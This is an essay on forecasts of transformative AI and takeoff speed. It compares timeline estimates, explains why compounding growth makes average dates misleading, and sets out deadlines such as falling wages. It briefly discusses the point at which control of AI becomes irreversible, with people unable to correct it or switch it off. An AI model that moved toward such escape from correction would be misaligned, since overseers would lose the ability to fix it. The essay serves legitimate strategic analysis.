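| Kokotajlo, March 2026 (since shortened) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, as Ord reports | AI that can do all remote work | median 2045 |

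Ord and the AI Futures Project forecast different milestones, so part of their disagreement is about definitions. But Ord gave only a 10% chance for the next three years, while the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds for the next 13 months. Someone who trusted both equally and ignored the difference in milestones would put the chance before 2028 at 25–30%. Ord gave his estimate before METR's report and may have changed it since.

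### Why an average date gives the wrong answer

Suppose an investor's wealth grows 30% a year until the transition. If the transition is certain to come in five years, wealth multiplies by 1.3⁵, or 3.7. If it is equally likely to come in two years or eight, the average wait is still five years, but wealth multiplies by either 1.7 or 8.2, for an average of 4.9.

The long wait raises the average by more than the short wait lowers it, because growth compounds. This difference is larger when growth is faster.

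| Growth | Five years for certain | Even chance of two or eight years | Certain wait that gives the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.16-fold | 1.16-fold | 5.1 years |
| 30% a year | 3.7-fold | 4.9-fold | 6.1 years |
| Doubling every year | 32-fold | 130-fold | 7.0 years |

At today's growth rate, an investor can safely plan around the average date. But if wealth doubles every year, the eight-year case accounts for 98% of the average gain, and a plan based on the five-year average misses most of that gain.

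Whether a larger average makes a saver better off depends on how much they want to avoid bad outcomes. With 30% growth, a saver who values each doubling of wealth equally (η = 1) would find the uncertain wait exactly as good as five certain years. One who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome (η = 2) would find it only as good as 3.9 certain years, and one who wants only the highest average wealth would find it as good as 6.1. All three could accept the same forecast and still disagree about how many years to plan for.

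The average number of years works well for estimating anything that grows by the same amount each year. If a worker puts $10,000 a year into cash and is equally likely to do so for two years or eight, they will end up with either $20,000 or $80,000. The average is $50,000, the same as saving for exactly five years. But if they lose their job after two years, they will have only $20,000 to pay the bills.

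### Whether the date marks the start or the end

The takeoff may already have started. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

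The end of the takeoff could still be far off. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is little help in estimating how long AI would then need to surpass experts in every other field. Data from those fields may be hard to collect, in which case the takeoff starts now but might not end for ten or twenty years.

Cotra thinks the gap between AGI and physical transformation explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests that many people who aren't worried expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. People with the shortest forecasts also tend to mean something milder by "AGI", which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can plan for it from the valley, but once they reach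 the mist, they can't tell which step took them inside.

Forecasters have also argued about whether a slower takeoff starts earlier. Christiano wrote in 2018 that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact sooner. This is true if superintelligence arrives on a fixed date, because a longer takeoff then has to begin earlier. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a fast takeoff, called this phrasing disingenuous. He said the date isn't fixed, since it depends on how readily AI improves, which the two sides dispute. In his picture, a slow takeoff starts shortly before a fast one would have peaked and reaches the same height later.

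The next table compares an eight-year takeoff with a six-month one.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | January 2028 | January 2036 |
| Fast takeoff with the same end | July 2035 | January 2036 |
| Fast takeoff with the same start | January 2028 | July 2028 |

If takeoff ends on a fixed date, a fast takeoff starts later, which gives people about eight and a half more ordinary years to work and prepare. If the start date is fixed instead, a fast takeoff leaves people 19 months until superintelligence. So a worker who wants as many normal years as possible might welcome a fast takeoff in the first case and dread it in the second.

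If AI progresses more slowly throughout, takeoff starts later and lasts longer. In the *AI 2027* scenario, takeoff runs through 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if that pace continued. Cotra likewise expects slower takeoffs to come with later first milestones.

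Hadshar and Lintz set out a case for the opposite link in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though they don't fully accept it. If developers build AGI while chips are scarce, it can spread and improve only as fast as factories supply more chips. If they hold back while chips pile up, AI might later make the sudden jump that Bostrom warned of. Coordination may also be easier while only a few Western companies lead.

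These views are compatible. Cotra and Yudkowsky compare possible worlds, and in those where AI is hard to improve, everything happens later and more slowly. Hadshar and Lintz compare choices within one world, where starting earlier might leave fewer idle chips.

Even so, starting early to get a slower takeoff is risky. One commenter guessed that delaying AI by six months now would mean losing three months later, when developers caught up using the accumulated hardware. The delay would then be worthwhile if a month during the takeoff is worth less than two months today. Another commenter thought time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, in which case the delay would not be worthwhile. A third objected that companies can start earlier but can't simply choose a slow takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology. If they hurry and the takeoff is fast anyway, they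 lose the early months without gaining time during the takeoff.

### Four deadlines in a different order

Mowshowitz lists six events that a countdown might refer to, including an effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. People deciding whether to save, give or claim resources early have at least four deadlines to consider.

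One relevant date is when wages fall. Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. It might lack the contacts, trust and practical experience that senior work requires, and it can't have experience of events that haven't happened yet. He estimates that it could take from six months to 20 years to become capable of senior work, depending on the job.

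A forecast discussed by commenters on Astral Codex Ten shows how much this lag matters. It gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and, by one commenter's account, a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of AGI. The chance of both is only 12.5%, and even then the jobs might last until 2037.

Another deadline is when ownership of AI companies settles. Outsiders can still buy shares, at least while the companies need their money.

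Control of AI becomes irreversible when people can no longer correct it or switch it off, or when a small group controls it and nobody can remove them. In the better outcome in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a few dozen technology executives and American officials end up with power. The last deadline is when countries or companies claim most of the useful resources in space. In the same scenario, people start to settle space around 2030.

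The table roughly illustrates when each deadline might fall, counted from the start of the takeoff in AI capability. The order of the deadlines matters more than the exact figures.

| Deadline | Six-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of leading AI companies settles | before the start or in the first weeks | gradually, over all ten years |
| Control of AI becomes irreversible | months 3–6 | years 5–10 |
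| Wages fall in most occupations | years 1–10 | years 2–10 |
| First large claims in space | years 3–5 | years 10–30 |

Takeoff could take much longer than ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which it lasts decades, because scarce computing power limits AI while regulation and factory construction limit its spread. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI had a 50% chance of going from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to 100% in under three years, and an 80% chance of doing so in under ten.

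In a ten-year takeoff, many people lose their wages before control of AI is settled, whereas in a six-month takeoff most lose them afterward. Ord thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI a popular policy, but in a fast takeoff the unemployed would start voting for restrictions after the decisions that mattered had been made. Ord also thinks that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to overtake private companies.

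A steady job is poor evidence that there is plenty of time to act. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ends. In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, AI improves itself for some months while outsiders see little new physical technology, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or less. Ten years might be a good forecast of how long a lawyer's income will last, but a regulator who relied on the same forecast might act more than nine years too late.

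The deadline for space is also less urgent than it may look from the table, because sunlight would stay plentiful for many doublings after the first claims. However, one country might write the rules long before sunlight became scarce.

### Forecasts that people can change

The AI Futures Project's November forecast holds only if nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose expert-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 under that condition, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027. The overall chance of arrival before 2028 is then 35%. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, so they would welcome a later arrival than they forecast.

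A slowdown may have begun. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, records that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI then joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace but made no specific commitments. Two weeks is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any forecast, but it would be a significant delay in a takeoff that lasts only a few weeks.

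In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord worked out when it makes sense to plan for only one takeoff speed. They thought a slow takeoff would be safer because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves, and because public concern might bring hundreds of times as much safety work. Research done beforehand therefore matters most in a fast takeoff, when there is little time to add to it.

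Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance. A research project would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in a fast takeoff, but by only a hundredth of a point in a slow one, where other people would soon do similar work. The fast case adds 0.2 points to the project's expected benefit and the slow case adds 0.008, so about 96% of the project's value comes from the less likely case. The researchers can therefore reasonably design the project as if takeoff will be fast.

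This reasoning fails for decisions that affect the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider AI that closely imitates the brain. Such AI would be hard to understand, which is especially dangerous in a fast takeoff. But a system that nobody understands may also be bad at redesigning itself, so building it could make a fast takeoff less likely. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

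| | Ordinary design | Brain-like design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a good outcome if takeoff is fast | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a good outcome if takeoff is slow | 90% | 90% |
| Overall chance of a good outcome | 70% | 84% |

Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would compare 50% with 30% and choose the ordinary design, although the brain-like one is better overall. If the brain-like design were also more dangerous in a slow takeoff, so that its 90% fell to 70%, its overall chance would be 66% and the ordinary design would be better.

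Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that technical safety researchers may assume a fast takeoff, but people choosing a strategy should not. They also warn that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage developers to build it.

Their advice to researchers assumes the problem is solvable. If a fast takeoff would end in disaster whatever anyone did, preparing for it would achieve little. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that nobody understands the problem's difficulty well enough for this objection to change the advice more than modestly. That is reasonable for a whole field, but an individual researcher whose method needs years of experiments on advanced systems should probably plan for a slow takeoff.

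A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay used similar reasoning to defend companies that speed up. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and speeding up cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, unused hardware determines the speed, and using it up early raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they hold back. Speeding up would still be better on average if it raised survival in the second world to anything above 6%, so the argument depends less on the 50% figure than on whether speeding up helps there at all.

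### When a single date is enough

Someone deciding whether to start a long project can often reduce the range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI to one number, the chance that it arrives before the project has an effect. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book kept 80% of its expected value.

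| Chance that AI arrives first | How much better the long project must be than a quick one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for AI. For someone who gives AI an even chance of arriving before 2028, a five-year project needs considerably more than a twofold advantage to be worthwhile. Ord also grants that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects. But founding a research field or an organisation can be worth 10 or 100 times as much as the alternatives, so even the last row doesn't rule out every slow project.

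A specific date also makes a forecast easier to test. Because *AI 2027* attached numbers to dates, Lifland and Kokotajlo could later measure how far actual progress lagged behind it. A forecast that ran from next year to after 2050 could not have been tested so soon. But many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction, though it was never the team's central forecast. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, the others' medians were later, and Scott Alexander described the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. Ord expected some people to dismiss its warnings if 2027 passed quietly.

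It would be dangerous for everyone to prepare for the same year, but one person can sensibly plan for one date if other people plan for the others. Ord recommends this kind of specialisation. Someone who can achieve something next year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to reach a senior government post in ten years shouldn't give it up because transformative AI might arrive first.

Governments and companies can sometimes plan around a trigger instead of a date. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration applies whenever progress doubles, whether that happens in 2026 or 2040, so the company doesn't have to predict the year. But it still has to recognise when the threshold has been reached. In the same week that Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold, Cotra concluded that it already had.
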